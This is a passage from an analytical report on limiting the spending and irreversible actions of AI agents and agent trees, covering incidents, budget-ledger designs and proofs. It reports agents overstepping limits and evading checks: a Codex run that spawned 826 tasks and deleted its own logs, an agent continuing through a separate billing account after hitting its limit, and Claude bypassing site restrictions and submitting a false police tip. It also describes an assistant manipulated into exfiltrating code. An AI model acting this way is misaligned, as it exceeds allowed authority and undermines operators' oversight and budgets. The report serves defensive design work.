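A call limit is a natural remedy for retry loops, and for delegation if it covers the sub-agents. Those two rows make up 38 entries, about a third of the catalogue. A call limit does much less about one of Khan's other examples, a single image that overflows the model's context 31 times over. A working spending cap would limit the cost in all eight rows.

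The share of a third is only a rough guide, because the raters agreed much less on the mechanisms (kappa 0.44). They reliably recognised only two, the lack of a clear view of costs and the cost of media. This may be partly because the mechanisms overlap. For example, a retry loop that resends a growing history fits two rows.

Many entries in the catalogue give no dollar amount, so it doesn't show a typical loss. The largest reported loss, about $2,150, makes up most of the total. In another entry, Claude Code got stuck while condensing its conversation history and cost one user $235 in four days.

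### Recurrence without a rate

Khan selected for signs of budget trouble, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur but not how common they are. To check whether the choice of projects had shaped the result, Khan also looked at 20 popular agent projects selected without the cost keywords. Twelve had at least one qualifying report, which makes it harder to attribute the problem to a few badly written libraries. But only one person labelled these reports, often from a title and first comment. The 12 in 20 figure is also a share of projects rather than runs, so a project with one overrun in ten million runs counts the same as a project with one in ten.

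The number of entries per year rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025. Khan doesn't take this as a sign that the problem is getting worse, because many more people were using agents. Agent use has grown even faster since then. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. A fivefold rise in overruns over those months would have been consistent with no change in the risk per user.

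The catalogue also doesn't include failures that never reach a public tracker, such as those in closed products and inside companies. That may be why three incidents reported in 2026 cost between three and 36 times as much as the largest loss in the catalogue.

### The accounting agent

An agent that corrected anomalies in a financial-services company's ledger ran up about $50,000 in charges in under an hour, with no attacker involved. It came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to fix the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives these details and attributes them to *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security company.

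The calls cost about $3.30 each and came at more than four per second. A limit of 200 calls would have stopped the agent in under a minute, at a cost of about $670. However, an agent that works through a whole ledger might need thousands of calls on an ordinary day, so 200 could be far too low. A limit of three failed attempts per record would fit better. The agent would then have left this record for a person to review and moved on to the next one.

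A rate limit of ten calls a minute would also have helped, since an hour of the same loop would then have cost about $2,000. An alert based on the cloud bill probably would have come too late. Wiggers reports in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* that billing data runs about a day behind agents' spending.

The loop also disrupted live business transactions, because the agent could write directly to the company's billing databases. It's less clear that a call limit would have prevented this, since the first harmful write may have come early. Churchill recommends that such an agent only propose corrections, which a person or a second check then applies.

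Churchill blames the lack of a hard ceiling but doesn't say what limits the company had set. Those details matter because the loop was reportedly recursive, and if it ran through sub-agents or new sessions, a separate counter for each one might have stayed low throughout.

### The Codex run

*OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) describes a case from July 10, 2026, in which a developer asked Codex to check the user interface of one part of a product. The agent started 826 child tasks and switched to a more powerful model, and neither step required the user's confirmation. The work spread to login systems, security audits and release preparation, at an estimated cost of $78,000. The user had set no spending cap. The agent deleted most of its own logs, so nobody can fully reconstruct why it kept going.

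Other evidence makes the story more believable without confirming it. In its safety documentation, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6, the model the agent reportedly switched to, goes beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 does, though still rarely. Two weeks before the run, Codex users complained that their allowances were running out unusually fast. Huxiu's *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that OpenAI traced this to several faults, including one that split tasks into unnecessary subtasks and another that kept retrying work in the background.

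The amount is plausible as well. Cross reports that 104 of the child tasks recorded about 147.9 billion tokens in total. daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens* reports that the OpenClaw creator's agents used 603 billion tokens in a month of deliberate Codex use. Without a setting that charges more for speed, those tokens would have cost about $300,000, or 50 cents per million. At this price, the 104 tasks alone would have cost about $74,000.

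A limit on the total number of child tasks would very likely have reduced the bill, but the savings depend on which tasks came first. The 826 tasks cost an average of $94 each, so 20 average tasks would have cost about $1,900. Twenty tasks as large as those in the group of 104 would have cost about $14,000. Codex's default cap on open agent threads wouldn't have limited the total number of tasks.

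Other users' experience also suggests that the number of sub-agents is a poor guide to usage. In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user compares a job that started 360 sub-agents with a colleague's similar job that started 352. The first job used 2.6 times as much, and the user attributes the difference to each sub-agent receiving a copy of a long conversation. Usage varies even more between sessions. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* examines an archive of 3,808 Codex sessions, 52 of which accounted for half of all input tokens. Those 52 used a mode that restarts the model almost immediately after each turn.

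A sensible setup for this job would have capped both the number of child tasks and total spending. The spending cap matters more because it would also have limited the cost of switching to a more expensive model.

### The $6,531 cloud bill

In May 2026, an agent working for a user called JertLinc3522 tried to join DN42, a network that hobbyists run to practise internet routing, and scan its addresses. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) documents the attempt, which left the operator with an Amazon cloud bill of $6,531.30.

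The agent had rented five large machines, each with 48 virtual processors. Cross (2026) estimates in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894.

Cross says most of the bill came from retries. When the deployment failed, the agent repeated it, and each attempt created more machines and other paid equipment. If so, a handful of calls did not do all the damage, even though a single command can rent all five machines. The size of the bill supports some explanation of this kind. For five machines to cost $6,531 in 24 hours, each would have to cost about $54 an hour, many times the normal price for one of that size. Cross isn't fully reliable, however. The article names Lan Tian as the agent's operator, but Lan Tian was the blogger who wrote about it. This error is also a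 reason to be careful with Cross's account of the Codex run.

If Cross is right about the retries, a limit of two deployments would have prevented most of the expense. An ordinary limit of 50 or 100 tool calls might not have, because the agent could have repeated the deployment many times before reaching it.

The more basic problem is that rented machines keep costing money after the agent stops. If a call limit had ended the run just after the last deployment, the bill would have kept growing. The limit could even have prevented the agent from switching the machines off. This operator needed a limit on what a call could buy, such as a maximum number of machines and a maximum hourly price, enforced by the cloud account.

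A limit in the cloud account also covers calls that never pass through the agent's harness. Wiggers describes a three-person agency that received a $14,000 bill in one day after attackers stole its access keys and used them to run AI models. A counter on the agency's own agents could not have recorded those calls.

| Agent | Reported activity | Reported cost | Limit that fits best | What could still go wrong |
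|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | More than 15,000 calls in under an hour | About $50,000 | Failed attempts per record, with a cap on total calls | Harmful writes in the first few calls |
| Codex | 826 child tasks | Estimated $78,000 | Total child tasks and total spending | Unwanted changes made within the budget |
| DN42 agent | Five large machines, with repeated deployments | $6,531 | Number and hourly price of rented machines | Smaller charges until someone switches the machines off |

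### When a limit took effect

Khan found no entry in which a budget control prevented an overrun before any user had paid for it. This is weak evidence about whether limits work, because a developer usually has no reason to file a bug report when a cap stops a stuck agent after 20 calls. Even if the developer filed one, it might not have met Khan's criteria.

People do complain when limits get in the way of legitimate work. One of Khan's entries describes a published example for Pydantic AI, a framework for building agents, that failed because it hit its own default token limit. In another, a maintainer of OpenAI's toolkit was asked about handling the turn limit gracefully and replied, "We don't have anything amazing here right now."

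The Codex faults of June 2026 are a better example of a limit that worked. Huxiu reported that some users lost their whole allowance after sending one message. For anyone on a fixed subscription who hadn't agreed to pay for extra use, the allowance capped the loss, whereas the developer in the July run had no such cap. OpenAI later restored the allowances.

A limit on one account may move the spending to another. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a developer describes splitting a large image and video analysis job among ten Codex sessions. One session reached the limit of the developer's subscription, then wrote a program that continued the work through a separately billed account. That program made 1,917 requests in a day, which cost about $453. The developer's bill for July came to $812, although the organisation's spending limit was set to $600.

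This is one user's account, but it is a more direct example of an agent working around a limit than the handover in OpenAI's July incident. The agent may only have been trying to finish its task, but the limit blocked one way of doing that and left another open.

Khan also tested how well several kinds of control limit spending, using a retry loop from the catalogue and a budget of about half a cent. Limits on steps or turns in three frameworks let spending reach as much as 1,395 percent of the budget, or around seven cents. Tools that added up the cost after each call allowed one call too many. Khan's own library, which sets aside the money before each call, kept spending within the budget. A turn limit is therefore likely to be a very inaccurate substitute for a spending cap, especially with models that write long responses.

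### Evidence about serious harm

Most of this evidence concerns wasted money. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* covers a broader set of incidents, in which money is a small part of the damage. It identifies 344 verified cases of harm caused by companies' AI agents between September 2023 and May 2026, drawn from more than 7,200 public reports. No outside attacker was involved in 188 of them.

Cyera classes 137 incidents as real-world damage, such as broken systems or lost money. About half of these involved deleted data or code. Only 10 or 19 involved financial harm, depending on which of its two sets of figures is correct. Cyera sells data security, so it has an interest in drawing attention to lost data, and a deleted database is more likely to make the news than an unexpected bill. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that spending controls miss much of what goes wrong.

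Stealing data can be as quick as deleting it. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Mandiant's staff persuaded a company's AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise. The assistant copied sensitive code to an outside account that the testers controlled. Such a theft can take very few calls, and a call counter may not flag any of them.

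Neither Khan's catalogue nor Cyera's collection measures how call limits affect serious harm, because both include only failures that happened, not those a limit prevented. Comparing companies that use strict limits with those that don't wouldn't isolate the effect of the limits either, because careful companies probably also grant their agents fewer permissions and make better backups.

A randomised trial would deal with that problem, but it would have to be very large. Suppose serious harm occurs in one run in 10,000 and a stricter limit would halve the rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 470,000 runs in each group.

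It would be much easier to publish how often agents reach their limits and a sample of what they were doing at the time. If nearly all the stopped runs were ordinary work, the limit would be disrupting users' work a lot for little protection. If many were loops, it would at least be saving money. OpenAI already has an automated, privacy-protecting way of analysing Codex use, which Johnston and colleagues used for their study, and the same approach could probably produce these figures.

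## How can one budget cover a whole tree of agents?

To limit a whole job, a developer needs a tree-wide budget, one allowance that covers the first agent and all its descendants. The agents can all draw on it directly, as processes in a Linux control group do. Alternatively, each agent can divide its own share among the sub-agents it starts, as Ethereum contracts do with gas.

### A common pot

Docker's agent tool lets a developer define a named budget and list it under every agent that should share it. In Docker's example, a main agent and a researcher share a budget of three cents. Suppose the main agent spends 1.2 cents, the researcher spends 1 cent, and the main agent spends another 0.7. That leaves 0.1 cents, so the tool lets the researcher take one more turn, which costs 0.22 cents. This brings the total to 3.12 cents, so the tool stops the whole run with a message that gives the budget's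 name and the amount used.

If each agent had its own copy of the three-cent budget, two agents could spend six cents and twenty could spend 60. Docker gives this as its reason for making agents share one budget.

The run went 0.12 cents over budget because the tool checks budgets only between turns. According to Docker, a run can overshoot by at most the cost of the turn in progress. When several agents work at once, each may have a turn in progress, so allowing for one extra turn per active agent would be safer.

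In several of the frameworks described earlier, a new user message restarts the count, but it doesn't reset Docker's shared budget. The user also can't choose to continue once the budget runs out, although the tool offers that choice when an agent reaches its turn limit. A new session starts with a full budget. Restarting the server also resets the budget, even if the agents resume a saved conversation, because the tool keeps its counts in memory. The tool doesn't enforce budgets on agents that run in an external harness, and calls to a model with no listed price add nothing to the dollar total.

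A separate budget for each session would have only partly helped the retailer in the earlier example. If the five agents in each of its 16 sessions had shared 50 calls, the total would have fallen from 4,000 to 800. To reduce it to 50, all the sessions in both departments would have had to share one budget.

### Joining calls with a trace identifier

Docker's tool runs the agents itself, so it can match each call to its session. If the agents run on different machines or in different frameworks, a gateway between them and the model can keep the count, but it needs some way to identify calls from the same job. LiteLLM uses a trace identifier, a label that the caller attaches to every model call.

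Suppose a developer has set a limit of $5 per session, and a call arrives with the label `session-abc-123`. LiteLLM looks up what that session has spent. If the amount is within the limit, LiteLLM forwards the call and adds its cost after the model responds. In LiteLLM's example of a refusal, the session has already spent $5.0032 because the last allowed call took the total past the limit.

A call without an identifier doesn't belong to any session, so the session limits can't track it. LiteLLM has a setting that rejects such calls with an error. If the developer leaves it off, a single helper that omits the identifier can work outside the budget while the recorded total stays low. Another setting rejects requests to start work with a particular agent if they lack an identifier, which suits agents that should run only as part of a larger job.

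These settings require a label but don't check that it is correct. An agent that writes its own requests could invent a new label for each call and never reach the limit, so the harness should attach the label where the agent can't change it. Session counts also expire after an hour by default, which could give a long or interrupted job a fresh allowance. LiteLLM sets these limits per agent, so an operator whose job uses several registered agents should test whether they share one total.

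Even with a correct label, a run can exceed its budget if two programs keep separate totals. Microsoft ran into this while testing TokenOps, its system for controlling the cost of agent runs. A research agent and a summarising agent ran as separate processes under the same label, with a limit of $2 for the run. Each process kept its own total, starting from zero, so together they could spend $4 without failing any check. The system passed all its tests despite this bug. Microsoft fixed it by moving the total into one ledger that both processes read and update.

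The gateway also needs such a ledger. According to LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits*, before version 1.109.0 each copy of the gateway kept its own budget periods for individual models, unless the operator had connected the copies through Redis, a shared data store. The cap on the gateway's total spending depends on a database. Without one, LiteLLM logs a warning at startup, skips the check and keeps serving requests past the limit. A gateway used for containment should instead refuse calls when it can't find the total, though LiteLLM's approach may suit a company that cares most about keeping its service running.

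### Dividing the allowance

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, describe a system in which a parent agent divides its budget before its sub-agents start work. The parent first sets aside a reserve, typically 10 to 15 percent, for coordination and unexpected costs. It can then divide the rest equally or in proportion to the work it expects from each sub-agent. If *B* is the parent's budget, *R* is the reserve and *w*ⱼ is the estimated size of sub-agent *j*'s task, the proportional allowance is

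*b*ⱼ = (*B* − *R*) × *w*ⱼ / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ).

Suppose a main agent has 100,000 tokens and keeps 10,000 in reserve. It expects a researcher, an analyst and a reporter to need tokens in the ratio 4:3:2, so it gives them 40,000, 30,000 and 20,000. The researcher finishes after using 28,000 and returns the other 12,000, which raises the reserve to 22,000. The analyst needs more, so the main agent gives it another 10,000.

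The researcher has used 28,000 tokens, the analyst and the reporter have allowances of 40,000 and 20,000, and 12,000 remain in reserve, so the total is still 100,000. This follows a rule called budget conservation, under which the allowances given to sub-agents, plus what the parent keeps or has spent, never exceed the parent's own allowance. The sum has to include the parent's own use, because if the main agent gave away all 100,000 tokens and then used 15,000 to combine the results, the job could use 115,000.

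As with gas, the rule applies at every level, so the whole tree has a fixed total even if the developer doesn't cap depth or fan-out. The researcher and all its descendants share 40,000 tokens, however many helpers it starts.

A shared budget is more flexible than a divided one, because a busy agent can use whatever the others don't need. But a single runaway agent can also empty it, and the others may then be unable to finish or clean up. If the parent divides the budget, a runaway agent can waste only its own share, but an idle agent may hold tokens that another could use. A developer can combine the designs by giving each agent a smaller limit within the shared budget. Docker's tool allows this, but it stops the entire run when any one limit runs out.

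### 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000

Ye and Tan tested their system on 50 research topics. For each topic, one agent collected material, a second analyzed it and a third then wrote a report, all under a parent budget of 100,000 tokens. The division rule held in all 50 trials, so the agents' allowances never added up to more than the parent's budget. In one trial, however, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the harness stopped it.

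These results are compatible because they concern different quantities. The division rule applies to allowances, which the harness can add up before any agent starts. The 40,000 limit applies to actual use, which the harness can measure only after a model call has finished. An agent that had used 35,000 tokens, for example, would still be within its limit and could begin a call that used another 21,000.

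The perfect record therefore shows that the software divided the budget correctly, but not that the agents stayed within it. If the other two agents had held the remaining 60,000 tokens and used them all, the job would have used 116,000. Ye and Tan acknowledge that their contracts can't stop one large call from exceeding a budget and are mainly useful for stopping the calls that would follow.

To limit actual use, the harness has to set aside the most tokens a call could use before allowing it. Suppose an agent has 5,000 tokens left and is about to send a 3,000-token prompt with a maximum response of 4,000 tokens. The call could use 7,000, so the harness should either refuse it or cut the maximum response to 2,000. One of the policies in Microsoft's TokenOps works this way.

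Setting aside the maximum works only if the maximum is reliable. Khan excludes reasoning models from the guarantee for the budget library described earlier, because providers bill for hidden reasoning that may not count towards the limit on a response. With Khan's default estimates, the library also sets aside roughly four to six times what a call turns out to cost, and other agents can't use the difference until the call ends.

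### Two agents, one balance

Suppose a ledger shows $10 and two agents each want to make an $8 purchase. The first agent's program reads the balance, and the second agent's program reads it too before the first has recorded its purchase. Both programs see $10, which is enough, so both purchases go ahead. Each program then subtracts $8 from $10 and writes $2 to the ledger. The agents have spent $16, but the ledger shows $2, as it would after one purchase.

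Programmers call this a race, because the result depends on which program acts first. The same fault lets two concurrent tool calls exceed a call limit. A race can easily happen by accident with model calls, since a program that checks the balance before a call and records the cost afterwards leaves a gap of several seconds.

Microsoft's TokenOps allows some of this risk by default. Each process checks a local copy of the total and updates the shared ledger after the call. This avoids waiting for the network, but the copy can be out of date. A stricter setting reads the shared ledger before every call. Even then, as with tool calls, the ledger must check the balance and set the money aside in a single step.

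Khan tested the race with three agents that each made one model call at the same time. Each call cost 23 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent). The naive version used a shared counter that checked the balance before each call and recorded the cost afterward. A second version locked the counter so that only one agent at a time could check the balance and set money aside. It set aside 31 units per call, a cautious estimate of the cost.

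The remaining version was written in the programming language Rust and divided the budget among the agents. There, a budget is an affine value, which a program can use at most once. Splitting a budget uses it up and produces smaller budgets that add up to the original. If a programmer tries to copy a budget, or use it after splitting it, the program won't compile. Khan ran each version 30 times.

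| Version | Budget, units | Agents allowed to run | Total spent, units | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Divided budget that can't be copied | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Divided budget that can't be copied | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

In the careless version, all three agents saw an untouched budget and went ahead. The lock prevented this because once one agent had set aside 31 of the 60 units, too few were left for another agent to reserve 31. The divided version stayed within a budget of 60 only because no agent could run, since each agent's share of 20 was smaller than the estimate of 31. With a budget of 100, each share was 33 and all three agents could run.

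The locked version was stricter than it needed to be. When the first call finished, it had used 23 units and 37 remained, enough for one more agent to set aside 31. If the program had made the other agents wait instead of refusing them immediately, two of the three could have run.

Even when a lock works, the compile error also protects against programmers who forget to use it. A locked counter is safe only if every part of the program that spends money uses the lock correctly, including code that someone adds a year later. With budgets that can't be copied, a program with this mistake doesn't compile. Khan translated one such program into Rust in three ways, and the compiler rejected all three.

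That protection is most valuable because testing can easily miss the fault. Khan also varied the budget and found that the careless version overshot only when the three calls together cost more than the budget, so a team that tested it with a budget large enough for all three would see nothing wrong.

This experiment shows how the race works, but not how often it happens in real products. Khan built the careless version to reproduce a pattern from the catalogue of overruns and set the model to give nearly identical responses each time, so the 30 runs are close to one run repeated 30 times. The compile error is also of limited use, because none of the 21 projects in the catalogue is written in Rust and, for a single agent, a four-line Python counter did just as well. Most importantly, the compiler restrains only the person who writes the harness, so it can't stop an agent that finds another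 way to spend money.

### How two payments become three

Locks and careful division still don't deal with an action whose outcome nobody knows. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how such an action can break a budget that every program has divided correctly. For example, a user allows two paid actions, and a coordinating agent gives one to worker A and the other to worker B.

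| Event | Actions the ledger shows as available | Payments actually made |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinator gives A and B one action each | 2 | 0 |
| B makes its payment | 1 | 1 |
| A sets its action aside and sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost | 0 | 1 |
| The controlling software stops waiting, treats A as dead and refunds its action | 1 | 1 |
| B receives the refunded action and makes another payment | 0 | 2 |
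| A's original payment goes through late | 0 | 3 |

The refund is the mistake because, when the software stopped waiting for a reply, it could not determine whether the payment service had never received the request or had received it and was slow to answer.

Waiting longer makes a late payment less likely but cannot rule one out, since a message can always take longer than the time allowed. Giving each payment a unique key, so that the payment service ignores duplicates, is not enough either. The key would stop A's payment from going through twice, but it would not stop B's second payment, which has its own key. Someone could ask for the third payment back, but by then the agents would already have exceeded what the user allowed.

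### Keeping uncertain actions charged

Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep counting an action against the budget until its outcome is known. Before the software sends the request, the ledger moves the action's allowance into a separate category for uncertain actions. A timeout can prompt the software to check what happened, but the timeout itself never frees the allowance.

The allowance can leave the uncertain category in three ways. If the payment service confirms the payment, the ledger records it as spent and returns any part that the payment didn't need. If the service proves that it never accepted the request and guarantees that it will reject the request if it arrives later, the ledger returns the whole allowance. If neither answer comes, an administrator can write the allowance off, after which nobody can use it.

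At every moment, the categories must satisfy

available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued.

"In transit" covers allowances moving between agents, and "reserved" covers actions that the software has prepared but not yet released for sending. Zhu and Wang separate reserved actions from uncertain ones because the two need different treatment after a crash. If the records prove that a request never left, the software can safely return its allowance without asking anyone.

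In the example, A's action would stay uncertain after the timeout. The ledger would show one action spent, one uncertain and none available, so it would block B's second payment. When A's payment went through late, the ledger would move it from uncertain to spent, bringing the total spent to two, as the user intended.

An allowance can also be counted twice when branches of a job merge. Suppose two agents each report to a reviewer that they have four units left, but these are the same four units, from a common parent. If the harness adds the reports, the reviewer gets eight. Zhu and Wang therefore let an agent combine allowances only if they are current and don't overlap, and combining them invalidates the originals. When they weakened these checks in a test model, four units became eight.

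Zhu and Wang prove that the budget holds under stated assumptions, and they tested parts of the design. They searched all 16,592 states of a small model with two units and two workers and found no violation. When they changed the model to refund actions after a timeout, they found a failure within a few steps. They also ran ten scenarios with real processes and databases, killing a process nine times at awkward moments, and the budget held in all ten.

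The tests give good reason to trust the logic but provide much less evidence of how the system would perform in practice, because they used no language models or outside payment services. The experiments with real processes also left out transfers between separate databases and the merging of branches.

### The price in blocked budget

This safeguard may leave some of the budget unused. Suppose an agent responding to an outage may make at most 20 changes to a live system. It attempts ten, and the replies to three of them get lost. The ledger shows seven changes used, three uncertain and ten available. Even if the three uncertain requests never arrived, the agent can't use their allowance until the system confirms that they didn't. If the system can't determine what happened to an old request, that allowance may stay blocked forever.

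The amount of budget that gets stuck therefore depends largely on the external service. Zhu and Wang's method works best with services that record each request, ignore duplicates, report outcomes when queried and can block requests that arrive late. With a service that only sends receipts, the ledger can still avoid an unsafe refund, but it may never be able to release the allowance for a request whose outcome is uncertain. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the ledger can keep its figures consistent but can't guarantee that they match what happened outside.

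A hostile agent could exploit the rule by starting actions that never finish, until its whole allowance is blocked. Dividing the budget helps because the agent can block only its own share. Zhu and Wang also recommend limiting how much each sub-agent can reserve and involving a person when large amounts stay uncertain for a long time.

It probably isn't worth doing all this for every call. If an agent refunds a timed-out web search and then repeats it, the worst result is usually one extra search. But a single extra payment or message to a customer can do real harm.

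### When the network splits

A shared budget can also be overspent if the agents lose contact with one another. Suppose two data centres share a budget with one action left when the connection between them fails. Each has a copy of the ledger that shows the remaining action. If both keep that action available, each could use it, and together they would exceed the budget by one.

Zhu and Wang prove that two data centres can't both keep an action available during a failure that cuts them off from each other without risking an overspend. If only one data centre receives a request, it must approve it, because the action is supposed to be available there. But neither can tell whether the other has also received a request, so if both receive one, both approve, and two actions go ahead when the allowance covers only one. Deciding at random doesn't remove the risk, because if each data centre sometimes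 approves, both will sometimes approve at once.

The operator therefore has to assign the action to one data centre in advance or block it until the connection returns. With 20 actions left, the operator could assign ten to each data centre before any failure, and both could then keep working safely while disconnected. But if one needed 14 actions and the other only two, the busy one would have to stop after ten, while eight went unused at the other.

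This is the strongest argument for dividing a budget when agents run in several places. When all the agents can reach one ledger, as they probably can in most jobs today, a shared budget is simpler and wastes less. The operator can reduce the waste from division by assigning more to places likely to have more work and by moving unused allowances before a planned disconnection.

### Every consequential call must reach the ledger

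Like a simple call counter, all these designs work only if every call that can spend the budget or cause an effect the budget is meant to limit passes through the component that keeps the ledger, and that component can refuse the call. Security engineers call this complete mediation. Zhu and Wang explicitly assume it in their proof, so the proof doesn't cover an agent that has its own credentials or some other route to the same service.

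Such routes are easy to overlook. A company might send all of an agent's cloud requests through a gateway but leave a cloud password in a file the agent can read. The agent could then rent machines directly, and the rental would not appear in the gateway's ledger. The agent might also buy something through a website in its browser, or use a tool that calls a second tool internally. When the Codex session described earlier reached its subscription limit, the agent continued through a separately billed account, so even an accurate count of subscription use would have missed the rest of the work.

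The gateway must also recognise the same action in different forms. If a developer limits deletions made with a file tool but not those made from the command line, an agent that has used up its allowance can keep deleting files from the command line. Zhu and Wang require the gateway to translate each request into a standard description of its effect before counting it against the budget, and to refuse any request it can't interpret. This can be manageable for payments through a single service, but it is much harder for an agent that can run any program it writes, because the gateway may not be able to determine what the program will do.

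Developers can close many of these routes without complicating the ledger. They can keep credentials in the gateway instead of giving them to the agent, and block the agent's other network connections. In Zhu and Wang's design, the gateway also rejects any new request without a signed permit from the ledger, so an agent can't skip the ledger by sending a request straight to the gateway.

An operator can check for gaps by trying to bypass the gateway and reach the model provider or the payment service from inside the agent's environment. If the attempt succeeds, the budget doesn't cover everything the agent can do. The operator can also compare the ledger with the provider's bill. Charges that appear only on the bill came from calls that were missing from the ledger or priced wrongly there.

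## Should limits count irreversible actions instead of calls?

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a site where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. Claude submitted the site's form, indicating that it might have information about one of the cases. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site's records listed the tip as spam and it never reached the police, who learned of it from Anthropic in October.

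No sensible cap on calls would have prevented this, because a harmless task on another page would take about as many calls. The harm depended on one action that the agent couldn't undo.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers four kinds of misbehaviour by Claude: submitting sensitive forms, running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using URL-shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that these cases had "minimal real-world impact". Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That removes the dangerous actions altogether, which is fine for a test but not for an agent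 whose job is to send things.

### A separate count for irreversible actions

An irreversible action has an outside effect that nobody can undo, such as a payment, a disclosure or a deletion without a backup. The simplest way to limit such actions is to give them their own counter.

A cap can be much tighter when it counts actions that honest work rarely requires. Suppose a coding job usually takes 200 calls, and the developer sets the cap at 400 to avoid interrupting longer jobs. A hostile agent could use all 400 for irreversible actions. Of the customer tool calls that Anthropic classified, 0.8 percent were irreversible. At that rate, an ordinary job would include one or two. The developer could add a cap of three irreversible actions, which would rarely interrupt honest work but would limit a hostile agent to three instead of 400.

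In Anthropic's web page test, the right cap was zero, because a cap of one would have let the false tip through. If a job needs irreversible actions and a single one could be disastrous, each one needs the prior approval that OWASP recommends.

A plain count also gives a $5 refund the same weight as a $50,000 transfer, and a note to one colleague the same weight as an email to every customer. A developer can reduce this problem by setting a separate cap for each type of action and limiting the size of each action. A more ambitious approach is to count riskier actions more heavily toward the limit.

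### One risk allowance for a whole tree

*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) proposes a system of this kind called Progressive Risk Vesting. In the paper's example, a coding agent has to repair a live service. It starts sub-agents to diagnose the fault and draft a patch, and these may start specialists of their own. Most of them work on a disposable copy of the code. Eventually, one asks for access to a password or permission to deploy its patch.

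Wang treats starting an agent and authorising it to act as separate decisions. Every sub-agent starts in a sandbox, such as a copy of the code with no network access, where outside controls make the harm in question impossible. Sandboxed agents use computing power but none of the risk allowance, so the tree of agents can grow wide and deep there without adding to the risk. Computing needs separate limits, because the tree could otherwise grow forever.

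To act outside the sandbox, an agent needs approval from a governor, a piece of software outside the model that controls the allowance. The governor handles each request as follows:

1. It rejects the request, or asks a person to narrow it, if the request breaks a fixed rule, such as one about permitted destinations.
2. It estimates the probability that the action will cause the harm.
3. If the estimate is more than what remains of the allowance, it refuses the request or asks for a narrower one.
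4. Otherwise, it deducts the estimate and authorises the action once.

The deduction stands even if the action goes well, and a retry requires another deduction. Nothing is deducted for a request that the governor refuses. A request that a person approves still has to go back through the governor, so human approval doesn't bypass the allowance. For a lasting power, such as a password, the estimate has to cover everything the agent could do while it holds it.

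Suppose the allowance for the repair is 1 percent. The governor deducts 0.4 percentage points for a deployment, 0.3 for access to a password and 0.2 for an email to customers about the outage, which leaves 0.1. If the deployment fails and the agent requests another at a risk of 0.4 percent, the governor blocks the request. The governor could approve a deployment to a single test server if its estimated risk were 0.1 percent or less.

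Wang compared this system with one that deducts from the allowance for every sub-agent as soon as it starts. In a simulation, a parent agent looked at several candidate solutions and carried out the most promising one. The allowance was 5 percent and each deduction was 1 percent, so deducting at the start limited the parent to five candidates. When only the chosen candidate counted against the allowance, the best number to generate was 14, and the average value of the results was 5.75 percent higher, after subtracting a small penalty for each candidate.

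The later charge could hardly have done worse than the earlier one, because it permits everything the earlier one does. The simulation also assumed that the 1 percent estimate was correct for whichever candidate the parent chose, which may be the hardest condition to meet with real agents.

### Why the allowance limits the risk

Let *δ* be the whole allowance, *aᵢ* the deduction for the *i*th authorised action, and *Hᵢ* the event that this action causes the harm. Wang's theorem has two conditions. The first is that each estimate is high enough, meaning that given everything the governor could know before approving the action,

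P(*Hᵢ* | history) ≤ *aᵢ*.

The second is that the deductions never add up to more than *δ*. If both hold, the probability that any action in the tree causes the harm is at most *δ*.

The proof is short. The chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, since adding them counts any overlap more than once. Therefore

P(any harm) ≤ P(*H*₁) + P(*H*₂) + …

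Each term on the right is the chance of harm given the job's history so far, averaged over all possible histories. The first condition limits that chance to *aᵢ* in every history, so the sum is at most the average of *a*₁ + *a*₂ + …. The second condition keeps that total at or below *δ* in every run, so its average is also at most *δ*.

The proof does not require the actions to be independent, and it allows the shape of the tree to depend on what the agents discover. It uses the same reasoning as the earlier upper bound of *np*, which was too high to be useful for a tree of 3,900 calls. If only the irreversible 0.8 percent of those calls could do harm, each with a risk of 0.001, the bound would fall to about 3 percent.

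The proof also shows how much wrong estimates weaken the guarantee. If the true risks can be up to ten times the estimates, the allowance guarantees only that the total risk is at most 10*δ*, so an allowance of 1 percent could mean a risk of 10 percent.

### When a parent selects which branch acts

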